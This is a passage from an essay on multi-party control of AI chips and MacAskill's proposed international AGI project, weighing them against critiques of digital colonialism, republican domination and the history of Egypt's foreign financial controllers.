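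Kenya's key makes a difference only when the four foreign keyholders split two against two. If each keyholder decided by tossing a coin, this would happen in 6 of 16 cases (37.5 percent), and every other keyholder would be equally likely to cast the deciding vote. But governments do not decide at random, and if the four were allies who settled their position in advance, Kenya's key would never matter.

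Changing the number of signatures helps the host in one way and hurts it in another:

| Signatures required, out of five | Foreign keyholders needed to block the host | Foreign keyholders needed to override the host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | Impossible |

If the host country holds one ordinary key out of five, the other keyholders can override it unless all five must agree. But requiring unanimity lets any single foreign government turn off the host's chips.

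For ordinary operating licences, I would expect blocking to be the bigger worry.

 

If the other keyholders override the host country, it can still cut the electricity to the chips. An override does more harm when the vote is about rules, because three foreign governments could then change what Kenya's chips may do, and if Kenya cut power to the chips, it would be unable to use them.

People who want a foreign veto to restrain abusive rulers (a case examined in a later section) need foreign governments to be able to block a country's chips. They should also want blocking to require more than one government, so that a single hostile power can't do it alone. One option, also discussed later, is to give some of the keys to the host's neighbours. *International Security Applications* suggests another, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough to keep the chips running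 (the top row of the table). If China and the United States were both on the list, a country would lose the use of its chips only if both refused to sign.

### Who would get a key

Under most of these designs, powerful states would hold the keys. In the basic arrangement in *International Security Applications*, a small set of "approvers" must all sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, but a majority of approvers can extend it if they cannot all agree on a replacement. The approvers would be major states or blocs with a lot of bargaining power. The paper argues for keeping the group small because a larger one would be slower and, under unanimity, its most risk-tolerant member would decide how strict the rules could be.

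Smaller states might have little reason to join such a system, so the paper suggests they could act together as one approver. Together they could veto new rules, but each country would have very little say. If a hundred countries shared a key and decided by majority vote, 51 would have to agree to block a new rule, which Washington could do alone.

Belfield proposes that the countries that make advanced chips form a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members could require features such as remote enforcement and multi-party control in every advanced chip they produced. Belfield sees an advantage for buyers, since members could export chips with these controls to countries they would not trust with ordinary ones. A country shut out by export controls might reasonably accept that bargain, but the producing countries would set its terms.

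The technology does not require a foreign keyholder. *International Security Applications* also describes a chip that needs a licence from the government of the country where it operates. A host state with this key would be safe from foreign cut-offs, but it could use the key against its own citizens, a kind of abuse the paper warns about.

### MacAskill's nine founding members

The philosopher William MacAskill specifies who would hold the key in his note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published in January 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He proposes that a group of democracies together develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He describes the note as work in progress and expects many of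 its details to be wrong.

The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of chips. None of the nine is in the Global South. Other countries, including China and Taiwan, could join later by buying equity. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

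If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights of its models and give each founding member part of the key. Six of the nine founders (two thirds) would have to agree to unlock the weights, so any four could block it. The five English-speaking countries would need a sixth member to unlock the weights, and the four chip-supplying countries could together prevent the others from doing so.

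MacAskill suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a secret as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each holder a different point on the curve. If the curve is a straight line, any two holders can combine their points to find the secret, but one holder's point alone reveals nothing about it. To require at least six holders, the designers would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

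The project's data centres would also have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members "have access to". The switches are meant to guard against defection by the United States, which might, for example, seize the data centres once AGI exists. It is unclear how many members would have to agree to trigger a switch. If one were enough, New Zealand could shut down the whole project, but if all nine had to agree, the United States could veto any shutdown. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept the switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

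The draft treaty at the end of the note does not mention the switches, but it requires two thirds of the votes to enforce the project's agreements, and the United States would have 52 percent. If using a switch counted as enforcement, the United States could veto the use of switches meant to restrain it.

The switches in MacAskill's scheme are meant to let rich democracies restrain the United States, not governments in the Global South. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, so the founders would have none to switch off in Nigeria or India. The scheme would affect poorer countries through its rules on votes, trade and chip sales.

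### What Nigeria and India would get

Votes in the project would be allocated by equity. The United States would have 52 percent, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. A further 10 percent would be reserved for countries "in good standing", which mainly means that they have not trained frontier models without permission. Countries, companies and individuals outside the founding group could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries would get votes.

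The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The main text also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty does not. Together the founders would have 67 percent of the votes, just over the threshold. Countries outside the group could not block a major decision that the founders agreed on. Even if they bought all 23 percent, and the reserved 10 percent also carried votes, they would have only 33 percent. They would have some influence when the founders disagreed.

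MacAskill models his project on Intelsat, the organisation that built and ran a global satellite network before it was privatised in 2001. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they used the system, so a country could gain influence by using it more. In MacAskill's project, a country would have to buy equity to gain influence, and 77 percent of the equity is already allocated.

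Half of the 10 percent reserve would go to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. Suppose all 193 members of the United Nations are in good standing and the founders also take their shares of the reserve. *The Population of the World (2024)* (Pison and Poniakina, 2024) puts India's population at 1,450.9 million, Nigeria's at 232.7 million and the world's at 8,162 million. The equal half would give each country about 0.026 percent of the project (5 ÷ 193). The population half would give India about 0.89 percent (5 × 1,450.9 ÷ 8,162) and Nigeria about 0.14 percent. In total, India would have about 0.9 percent and Nigeria about 0.17 percent.

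A country needs more than 1 percent of the investment in the project to get a seat on its board. MacAskill does not say whether the reserved equity, which is a gift, counts as investment. If it does, India would be close to 1 percent and Nigeria far below it. If the founders also took nothing from the reserve, India's share would rise to just over 1 percent and Nigeria's to 0.18 percent. If the project raised $1 trillion, which is what MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade, Nigeria would have to invest about $8 billion to get a seat, or about $10 billion if the gift did not count.

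Countries in good standing would get other benefits, including a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade, and the founders would have enough votes to decide who had lost it. The draft treaty lists the right to buy frontier chips, such as H100s or better, as a benefit of membership, so a country that followed the rules but did not invest would apparently have to rely on models that others ran for it.

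MacAskill admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he is not happy about it. But he argues that it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI, since the United States is essential to the project and would not accept less influence. He thinks the likely alternative is that one country makes all the decisions. If he is right, Nigeria might be better off with 0.17 percent of this project than with no share in an American one.

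This defence explains the American majority better than it explains the choice of the other eight founders. Giving India a tenth key would not reduce the American share of votes, and MacAskill does not argue that Washington would refuse it. He chose those eight because they already share secrets with the United States or can threaten its chip supply, and India meets neither condition.

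## The objection that foreign control keeps poorer countries dependent

A country can rent AI from abroad for years without anyone cutting it off. Critics of digital colonialism object to this arrangement even when it runs smoothly, because they think it stops the country from ever building its own. Their economic argument has five steps:

1. Foreign companies own most of the chips, data centres and models that a poorer country uses.
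2. People in that country pay rent to use them, and supply data that improves them. (Rent here means whatever a seller can charge above a competitive price because customers have nowhere else to go.)
3. The profits, and the skilled jobs they pay for, gather where the owners are.
4. The owners invest the profits and data in better products, while the poorer country has less money and fewer experts to compete with.
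5. The country therefore has to rent the next generation of technology too, and the gap reproduces itself.

Few people dispute the claim about ownership, since five US companies own most of the world's AI compute. The claim about reinvestment matters most, because without it the objection would be about high prices rather than dependence. If that claim is false, a country could rent compute for a decade, learn from its suppliers and then compete with them.

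### From Nkrumah to digital colonialism

In *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism* (1965), Kwame Nkrumah, then president of Ghana, defined a neo-colonial state as one that is independent in theory but whose economy, and through it politics, outsiders direct. They might make it buy their manufactured goods, place their own officials in its government, or control its banking system. These outsiders need not be the former colonisers. In South Vietnam the United States had taken over from France, and in the Congo Nkrumah blamed international financial companies. His definition can therefore cover American or Chinese technology companies in countries that neither the United States nor China ever ruled.

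Nkrumah accepted foreign investment in non-aligned countries such as Ghana, as long as it followed a plan written by the host government. He thought investors might earn more there than in a neo-colony. "The question is one of power," he wrote. By that standard, a foreign-owned data centre in Accra is acceptable if Ghana decides what it is for.

In *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch (1950) argued that the industrial centres had kept far more of the gains from rising productivity than the "periphery" had received through trade. Economists had generally held that Latin America could export food and raw materials and leave manufacturing to others, because a coffee exporter would benefit as more productive foreign factories made goods cheaper. Prebisch wanted Latin America to industrialise, though with more foreign trade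 and some foreign investment. He also warned that neighbouring countries were setting up the same industries, which made them less efficient. Governments that each want a national AI data centre risk the same inefficiency.

Some later dependency theorists concluded that poor countries could not develop at all within this system. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a Brazilian sociologist and later president, disagreed. In a 1972 article, *Dependency and Development in Latin America*, he pointed out that foreign companies had moved from mines and plantations into factories. Manufacturing made up 7 percent of US direct investment in Latin America in 1929 and 34 percent in 1968. Volkswagen wanted to sell cars to Brazilians, so it needed Brazilians with money. Brazil could grow, and some Brazilians could do very well, while the country still relied on foreigners for the technology to make the cars. A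 book of the same title, first published in Spanish ten years before the English edition (Cardoso and Faletto 1979), treats development as a social process as well as an economic one. Cardoso later complained, in *The Consumption of Dependency Theory in the United States*, that debates about dependency kept reducing the subject to pairs of opposites.

Cardoso's version accepts that imported technology often makes people richer, so evidence of such gains does not refute it. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, studied 12 African countries as undersea cables reached the coast. Employment rose in places that got fast internet compared with places that did not, and average incomes rose too. African investors owned much of two of the main East African cables, so the study is better evidence about imported technology than about foreign ownership.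 Cardoso would expect such gains, but would also expect the equipment to keep coming from abroad. A country with rising incomes might reasonably accept that.

According to Nothias's *An intellectual history of digital colonialism* (2025), activists applied this vocabulary to the internet before most academics did. One of their targets was Free Basics, a Facebook programme that let people in poorer countries use a few websites, including Facebook, without paying for data. India's telecoms regulator banned such schemes in February 2016. Marc Andreessen, who sat on Facebook's board, tweeted that anti-colonialism had been economically catastrophic for India, and then had to apologise. Free Basics users were also sometimes charged because of technical faults. These faults cost users about $7.8 million a month in the year to July 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Nothias cites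 in NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*.

India's ban on Free Basics did not spread to Africa, where the programme kept expanding. Nothias (2020) gives two main reasons. Facebook publicised the programme less and spent more time with civil society groups, while African digital rights activists were busy opposing their own governments over censorship, internet shutdowns and the lack of privacy laws.

The term "digital colonialism" came into wider academic use with a 2019 article by Michael Kwet, who studied education technology in South Africa. In the abstract, which Statewatch reprints, Kwet accuses US multinationals of using their control of software, hardware and networks to collect rent and watch users. In a later essay, *Digital colonialism*, he compares data to the raw materials that empires shipped home, turned into manufactured goods and sold back to the colonies. He also describes a feedback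 effect, the reinvestment step in the argument above, in which better data makes a better service, which attracts more users, who supply more data.

Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, use the similar phrase "data colonialism" for a different idea, that companies are appropriating human life by turning it into data, much as Europeans once appropriated land. They insist that this is literally colonialism. The companies they list include Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and the people whose lives are turned into data are in London and Beijing as well as Nairobi. Calzati (2021), in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, objects that they treat colonialism as having a fixed essence and neglect its material history. Their theory also doesn't explain why Kenya should be worse off than Britain, so Kwet's version is more useful for the argument about dependence.

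### What scholars in Africa, Latin America and India claim

African critics have focused on what imported AI displaces. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argues in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that Western systems fit African problems badly, crowd out local products and leave the continent reliant on Western software and infrastructure. Salami, writing from Lagos, builds on this argument in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa’s future development* (2024). Salami adds that profits from Africans' data often leave the continent, but also credits the companies that profit with bringing internet access to places that lacked it. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, argues more broadly in *The New Empire of AI* (2025) that AI is deepening inequality between countries.

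The Latin American scholars focus more on knowledge. Paola Ricaurte, who teaches in Mexico, starts from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's "coloniality of power", the idea that colonial hierarchies of race and knowledge outlived colonial rule. In *Data Epistemologies, The Coloniality of Power, and Resistance* (2019), she argues that treating data as the best way to know the world imposes one such hierarchy. Her objection would still apply to a data centre bought from its foreign owners if the new owners used it in the same way.

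The Argentine economist Cecilia Rikap sees a monopoly on knowledge as the important asset. In Kwet's summary, her *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021) argues that technology giants use their patents and know-how to control formally independent companies and collect rent from them. Apple, for instance, does not need to own the factories that assemble its phones. The giants also absorb research from universities, and poorer universities often lack the money to patent or defend what they discover. On this account, Brazil could own every data centre on its soil and still pay the technology giants most of the rent it pays them now.

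Parminder Jeet Singh and Anita Gurumurthy developed their views at IT for Change, a research organisation in Bengaluru, India. Singh has argued for "digital industrialisation", in which a developing country builds its own digital companies and communities have economic rights over the data they generate. He sat on an Indian government committee that proposed such community rights in 2020. In *The Intelligent Corporation* (2020), Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami examine how companies use data to gain power over other parts of the economy, a concern that applies to Indian companies as well as American ones.

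These scholars disagree about whether national ownership is a cure. Singh comes closest to treating it as one, since it would keep profits and expertise in the country. Azeez (2026), in *Southeast Asia's costly AI bargain with US tech giants*, is much more sceptical. Telecoms companies such as India's Bharti Airtel and Reliance and Indonesia's Telkomsel give American AI developers access to nearly a billion customers, along with payment systems and regulatory cover. In return, according to Azeez, the region gets little more than 6 to 18 months of free apps. Azeez describes the telecoms companies as intermediaries with monopolistic ambitions of their own, and wants the public to own AI collectively.

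In *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter, the historian Quinn Slobodian identifies the comprador, a local middleman who profited from foreign trade, as a colonial precedent for these companies. He also thinks that critics of digital empire neglect the nation-state, which historically replaced empires. They avoid it partly because China, the most successful example of digital nationalism, censors its citizens, and partly because many of these critics think formal independence changed too little when the old empires ended.

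Azeez is right that an Indian billionaire may treat workers no better than an American one does. But the argument about dependence concerns the gap between countries, and ownership affects that gap. India can tax Reliance's profits more easily than OpenAI's, and Reliance is more likely to spend them in India. Whether ordinary Indians get any of the money depends on Indian politics.

### Rents, lock-in and skills

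There is reasonable evidence that customers pay rent on AI compute. Nvidia's gross margin has exceeded 70 percent in recent years, so less than 30 cents of each dollar of sales covers the direct cost of its products. Some of the rest pays for research, but a company with close competitors could not charge so much. Nvidia also sells software for its chips. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, commercial use of Nvidia's NeMo tools for building models requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year, although the tools themselves are open source. At that price, the $4.2 million grant for the University of Cape Town's shared facility would license about 930 chips for one year, not including the cost of the chips. A university could use the free version for research, but a start-up that wanted to sell its model might have to pay.

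Other evidence of rent is weaker. CCCB Lab's *Countering Digital Colonialism* repeats Kwet's example of Uber, which takes 25 percent of each fare in South Africa and sends its profits to the United States. The commission also has to cover the cost of running the service, so the 25 percent figure is not a measure of rent.

Cloud customers do seem to find it hard to switch providers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent do so in a given year. Moving data out can be expensive, and engineers who know one company's tools have to learn another's. Microsoft has contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments, and Kwet expects pupils who grow up with its software to prefer it when they become developers. The shift to the cloud has also weakened an older way to avoid dependence, which was to use free and open-source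 software. A Peruvian ministry can inspect and change a program on its own computers, but not one that runs on Amazon's.

The claim that users hand over valuable data is harder to assess. Kwet writes that cloud services provide companies with data to train their AI, which is plausible for consumer apps. But the big cloud companies generally promise business customers not to train on their data, so a bank in Lima that rents accelerators probably gives them money but no training data. Salami also complains that AI models work badly for Africans because developers trained them on data from other people, which suggests that companies have often neglected African data instead of collecting it. Companies can do both, since clicks that help to sell advertisements may do little to improve a medical model, but the value of the data that poorer countries supply remains uncertain.

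The most important question for the reinvestment step is what happens to skills, and most of the evidence consists of examples. In *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (2026), Bulelani Jili found that Kenya's programmes to train people in AI, cybersecurity and data science bring foreign technology companies into public institutions and prepare Kenyans mostly for the lower-value parts of the industry. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*. Their skills are presumably worth most to employers who use Nvidia's products.

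The low-value jobs pay very little by rich-country standards. The same paper reports that Scale AI, an American company that hires people to label data, paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language. Salami cites content moderators in Kenya who earned as little as $1.50 an hour for watching graphic footage. Wages like these show who gets the smallest share of the industry's income, but not that the workers would have earned more without it. Kwet's figure for a content moderator in India, $3,500 a year, was well above India's income per person at the time, which was roughly $2,000. (It says nothing about the psychological damage, which Kwet also describes.)

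Taiwan is the best counterexample to the claim that the gap reproduces itself. It was a Japanese colony until 1945, and it began making chips with technology licensed from the American company RCA. When Taiwan's government helped to found TSMC in 1987, the Dutch company Philips bought more than a quarter of the shares and supplied technology. TSMC now makes almost every leading AI chip. Defenders of the dependency argument can fairly reply that few countries have had both American support and an effective state that planned for the long term, as Taiwan did. But they would then be conceding that foreign technology and capital can end dependence if a government gets the right terms, which is much the same as what Nkrumah and Prebisch thought.

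### The comparison with oil

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* compares sovereign AI products with twentieth-century oil concessions, which gave American and British companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as a builder of the nation, in language close to Nvidia's today. The Iraq Petroleum Company took the country's name, but one scholar quipped that only the location of the oil was Iraqi. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company used complicated royalty formulas, which helped it turn political disputes over profits into technical ones.

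Producing countries eventually nationalised their oil, but most still depended on foreign expertise. The oil companies had trained local people to operate particular machines, while research and engineering stayed abroad. New contracts in the 1970s gave governments more formal authority, but governments that could not scrutinise a company's operations had little real control. The paper recommends that governments measure how much technology a sovereign AI deal transfers, and distinguish skills that work with any supplier from skills tied to one. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, offers a model by scoring its suppliers on how many Saudis they train, what they pay them and how much research they do in the country.

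The paper acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. Oil companies came for something the host country had, whereas AI companies come to sell something, which leaves the host with less bargaining power. Saudi Arabia could take over Aramco gradually, hire foreign engineers and earn enormous revenue because the oil was under its own soil and buyers needed it. A government that nationalised a data centre would own chips that lose much of their value within a few years, and it would need the original supplier to replace them. It could offer land and electricity, but so could many other countries.

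Nationalising oil could also go badly. After Iran took over its oil industry in 1951, Britain organised a boycott, and in 1953 Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister responsible. But where nationalisation succeeded, it brought in a great deal of money even though technical dependence continued. The oil record supports the critics' worry about skills more than it supports the view that ownership without skills is worthless.

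Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also describes data as a natural resource, and warns countries against exporting it for others to "refine" into AI and sell back to them. This is close to Kwet's argument, but Huang's solution is for each country to refine its own data, in practice usually on Nvidia's chips. Couldry and Mejias object to calling data the "new oil" because data, unlike oil, exists only when someone chooses to record it, and they think the phrase hides that choice.

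### Whether Chinese suppliers change the pattern

Jili divides Africa's digital economy into layers. Chinese companies build much of the infrastructure and sell most of the phones, American companies dominate operating systems and apps, and African companies such as Safaricom and MTN sell the connections. Kenya therefore depends on both China and the United States. When Huawei equips a Kenyan network, the profits and advanced engineering jobs still go abroad, just as they would if an American company had done the work.

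Kwet considers China a much smaller problem, because most of its technology companies dominate only at home. He cites the political economist Sean Starrs, who put the US share of profits in software and IT services at 76 percent and China's at 10 percent. Those figures are at least five years old, and they measure profits, which are a poor guide to who built a country's networks.

A second supplier can still improve a country's terms. Nkrumah wrote that a neo-colonial state may be unable to do without a master but "may still have the ability to change masters", which gives it some bargaining power. He was writing about the Cold War, but a Kenyan minister negotiating with Microsoft is in a better position if Huawei has also made an offer. DeepSeek's free weights help even more, because Malaysia owes no fees on a model it has already downloaded. But no supplier gives chips away, and Huawei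 makes too few to be much of an alternative to Nvidia.

### Colonialism or market concentration

Europe and Canada make many of the same complaints. The European Union wants its own AI infrastructure, and Canada presents domestic compute as the way to stay competitive and independent. A French minister has accused American cloud companies of "sovereignty-washing", which means selling services as European while keeping control of them. Three American companies have about two thirds of the world's cloud market, and their customers in Toronto face much the same prices and switching costs as those in Nairobi. If Canada has the same problem, colonialism may be the wrong explanation. Slobodian thinks calling the power of transnational companies an "empire" does no harm but adds little to the analysis, although he accepts that the word can mobilise people.

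Some activists who use the language of colonialism propose remedies normally used against monopolies. The Guatemalan lawyer Renata Ávila told Internet Health Report in 2018 that ending digital colonialism required regulatory reform in the spirit of antitrust law. She admitted that campaigning against free but limited internet services could leave people disconnected, at least for a while. The trouble with her remedy is that the authorities best able to break up Amazon or Google are in Washington, and their job is to protect American consumers. Kenya's competition authority can fine Google but cannot break it up.

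The monopoly also burdens some countries more than others. An American hospital pays Nvidia's high prices too, but the United States can tax the profits, and Slobodian notes that more than half of Americans own shares in the big technology companies, directly or through pensions and other funds. Kenyans own far fewer of these shares. Europe is somewhere in between, because Europeans own less of these companies than Americans do, but no technology company wants to lose the European market. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* points out that Britain and EU countries, which now worry about their own sovereignty, once supported the oil companies that limited the sovereignty of others.

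The gap comes partly from government policy, not only from the market. The AI Diffusion Rule put Canada in the top tier and every African country in a lower one, a ranking unrelated to Nvidia's market share. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that controls based on amounts of compute hold back local innovation in the Global South and push countries into renting software and infrastructure from the North. The rule never took full effect, so their argument is more a prediction than a finding, but antitrust law would not fix the kind of dependence they describe.

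Market concentration therefore explains most of the lock-in and rent in both rich and poor countries. Colonial history may help explain why some customers have so little money and bargaining power. The colonial comparison fits best where a foreign government ranks countries and decides what each may buy.

### Táíwò's objection and African agency

The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects to this kind of explanation in general. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), he accepts decolonisation in its original sense of political independence, but rejects the demand that former colonies purge themselves of every idea and institution with a colonial past. He argues that this treats colonialism as the cause of everything that has happened in Africa since, and denies Africans credit for what they have adopted, changed and chosen for themselves. The book is mainly about philosophy, language and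 politics, but its argument can easily be extended to data centres. If a Kenyan ministry signs a bad contract with Microsoft, blaming digital colonialism understates the ministry's own responsibility.

A country can be dependent even when its leaders have real choices, and the better critics of digital colonialism recognize this. Jili says that African states negotiate over technology and shape it, though within limits that others set. Nkrumah blamed local rulers who drew their authority from foreign backers and so had little interest in educating their people. The compradors Slobodian describes also made choices, and empires relied on them. Some leaders may have chosen dependence because they benefited from it.

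Táíwò's objection is strongest where African governments could act on their own. Salami reports that 36 of Africa's 54 countries had data protection laws in 2023, and that only 26 of those had an authority to enforce them. A parliament can pass such a law or fund a regulator without approval from a foreign supplier such as Nvidia. The objection is weaker for chips, because no decision Ghana's parliament could make this year would give the country an alternative supplier comparable to TSMC.

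## The objection that a foreign veto is rule without consent

Critics of digital colonialism object that people whom Ghanaians did not elect and cannot remove would decide what Ghana's computers may do. The economic argument would fail if foreign companies charged Ghana fair prices, trained its engineers and helped it build its own AI industry. This political objection would remain, because making Ghanaians richer would not give foreigners the right to decide.

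### How a keyholder can rule without refusing anything

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit (2016) argues that you are free in a choice only if nobody has the power to interfere in it without your permission or control. This is a stricter standard than most people would apply to a newspaper, which they would call free if nobody stops it from publishing. For Pettit, someone with that power dominates you even if they never use it. A kind slave owner may let a slave do as he likes for years, but the slave still has to keep the owner in a good mood.

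Suppose a foreign government has licensed every chip in a Kenyan data centre, on time, for ten years, and has not interfered with Kenya. Kenyan ministers still know that it could, so they have reason to consider its reaction before they vote at the United Nations or give a telecoms contract to Huawei. If they drop a plan to avoid trouble, the licensing records will show only another approval. A perfect record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the veto does no harm. Pettit suggests a "straight-talk test" for such relationships: the two countries' representatives should be able to bargain without one having to beg or the other being entitled to give orders.

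Domination comes in degrees, because interfering can be easier or harder. A cloud company with five close competitors has little power over its customers. A keyholder that has to give reasons and answer to an independent court has less power than one that decides case by case, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security does with licences for remote access. Switching off chips that Kenya has already paid for clearly counts as interference. It is debatable whether refusing to sell the next shipment does, since nobody owes Kenya chips, but Pettit's examples of domination include an international agency that threatens to withhold important assistance unless a state does what it wants.

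Pettit thinks the domination of a state matters only because of its effect on the citizens. If Kenyans elect a government to carry out a policy and a foreign keyholder can make that policy too expensive, the voters have lost some of their control over their state. Stephen David Cooke's *In the Data Age, Digital Sovereignty is a Decolonization Project* makes a similar complaint about data that foreign companies hold under foreign law, and calls a country's loss of control over its digital policy a "silent surrender".

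### Colonialism without cruelty

A defender of foreign keys could accept all this and still object to the word "colonialism", which brings to mind massacres, forced labour and stolen land. The political theorist Lea Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* that even benign colonialism is wrong, because it sets up a political association that denies some members equal and reciprocal terms. The inequality can lie in the terms themselves or in how the parties agreed them, for example if one side imposed them. Ypi compares colonial rule to a forced marriage, which would be wrong even if the husband turned out to be kind.

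The AI Diffusion Rule fails on both counts. The United States wrote it alone, and it gave a buyer in Lagos fewer rights than a buyer in Oslo. MacAskill's proposed AGI project does little better, since its founders would set the rules and could outvote everyone who joined later. A threshold scheme that host states helped to write and in which they held equal keys would fare better on Ypi's account.

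But colonialism, as Ypi defines it, also involves one people subjugating another and controlling its territory politically and economically. A veto over chips is much narrower. She groups colonialism with related wrongs, including "seriously unequal alliances", a term that probably fits most chip controls better. Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan instead think colonialism is wrong fundamentally because it denies autonomy, a view that *What’s (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* criticises. A licensing system that one country imposes on another would be objectionable on either view.

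### What anticolonial leaders asked for

Pettit's ideal comes from a European tradition that runs from Rome through the Renaissance, but African and Caribbean leaders reached a similar ideal by a different route. In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), Adom Getachew argues that Kwame Nkrumah, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, Michael Manley of Jamaica and others thought formal independence would leave a new state exposed to outside pressure unless the international order also changed. They therefore tried to establish a legal right to self-determination, then to unite small states into regional federations, and in the 1970s to rewrite the rules of world trade. The federations soon collapsed, and rich countries rejected the trade proposals.

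These leaders objected to outside power over their countries when their countries had no share in it, not to all outside power. Nkrumah and Eric Williams of Trinidad were willing to hand over newly won sovereignty to a federation because its members would govern it together. Their example undercuts the idea that any outside check on a state is colonial.

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), known as resolution 1514, calls "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" a denial of human rights. It states that all peoples have the right to determine their political status and pursue their own development, and that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying independence. No state voted against it, but nine abstained, including the United States, Britain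 and France. General Assembly resolutions do not usually bind states, but in 2019 the International Court of Justice treated this one as a statement of customary law on self-determination.

Two years later, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1803, *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1962), by 87 votes to 2 with 12 abstentions. It recognises a right of "peoples and nations" to control their natural wealth. A government could cite it when refusing land, water or electricity to a foreign data centre, but the resolution gives nobody a claim to Nvidia's chips, which are not a natural resource. It also requires states to honour foreign investment agreements they entered into freely, so its supporters evidently did not regard every binding promise to foreigners as subjection.

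The first article of Resolution 1803 (1962) counts against some of the governments that cite it, because it requires peoples and nations to exercise their right to sovereignty over natural resources for national development and the well-being of the people. A president who spends the country's oil money on a surveillance system to track opposition voters can hardly claim to be doing that, but the resolution does not authorise anyone abroad to stop him.

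### Why a promise of protection makes critics suspicious

Defenders of a foreign veto say it could protect citizens from their own rulers. This argument is familiar to many people in former colonies. In the 1530s the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria rejected several of Spain's claims to the Americas but accepted that Spaniards could use force to save innocent people there from tyrannical rulers and human sacrifice. In 1856 the East India Company annexed the Indian kingdom of Awadh, arguing that its king governed badly. The following year, much of Awadh rose against the British.

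Ethiopia is the most uncomfortable example because slavery did exist there when it joined the League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN. Other members used this to demand reforms. In Getachew's account, Ethiopia and Liberia had heavier obligations and fewer rights than other members, and they faced the possibility of intervention. She tells Nic Paget-Clarke (2025), in *Interview with Adom Getachew*, that Italy justified its 1935 invasion of Ethiopia as a humanitarian intervention that would advance the League's aim of abolishing slavery. Mussolini's forces then used poison gas on Ethiopians.

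This history gives critics a good reason to ask who decides when a government has become abusive, and whether anyone can take the power away from the protector afterwards. Both questions came up in Egypt, where foreigners first controlled the ruler's spending and later occupied the country. The history does not prove that every promise of protection is false, since slavery was still wrong when Mussolini denounced it.

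### The foreign controllers of Egypt's finances

When Ismail became ruler, or khedive, of Egypt in 1863, it was a self-governing province of the Ottoman Empire with a foreign debt of about £3 million. By 1876 he owed more than £90 million. He had spent money on railways, irrigation canals, schools, palaces and wars, and his lenders had charged him heavily. He received only about £20 million from an 1873 loan with a face value of £32 million. In 1875 he sold his shares in the Suez Canal to the British government for just under £4 million, and the following April he suspended payments on part of the debt.

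European creditors and their governments pressed Egypt's ruler to accept supervision. In May 1876 he created the Caisse de la Dette, a commission of Europeans who received revenue set aside for the creditors. In November he appointed two controllers-general, an Englishman to oversee revenue and a Frenchman to oversee spending, an arrangement that became known as the Dual Control. He formally set up both bodies by his own decree, but he had little choice, and his subjects had no say.

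Debt payments now took well over half of the state's revenue. In 1877 the Nile flood was poor, and famine followed in Upper Egypt. France insisted that Egypt pay its creditors in full in May 1878, and Britain supported the demand. Tax collectors forced peasants to hand over the money, and some peasants had to sell their crops before harvest for a fraction of their value.

For a few months in 1878 and 1879, Europeans even sat in the cabinet, with an Englishman as finance minister and a Frenchman as public works minister. To save money, this government put about 2,500 army officers on half pay, although it already owed many of them wages. Ismail used the resulting anger to dismiss the European ministers. Britain and France then persuaded the Ottoman sultan to depose him in June 1879 and put his son Tawfiq in his place.

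Tawfiq restored the controllers. A decree of November 1879 let them investigate any public service and demand any document. They could attend cabinet meetings and speak there, but they could not vote or formally run a ministry. Egypt could not dismiss them without the consent of the British and French governments. Although the controllers could only investigate and advise, ministers who had just watched those two governments remove a khedive were unlikely to ignore their advice.

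Some of that advice was good for ordinary Egyptians. In 1880 the government lowered the interest on the debt and abolished the poll tax and various petty taxes. But it also limited its spending on Egypt to roughly half of the revenue and reserved most of the rest for creditors.

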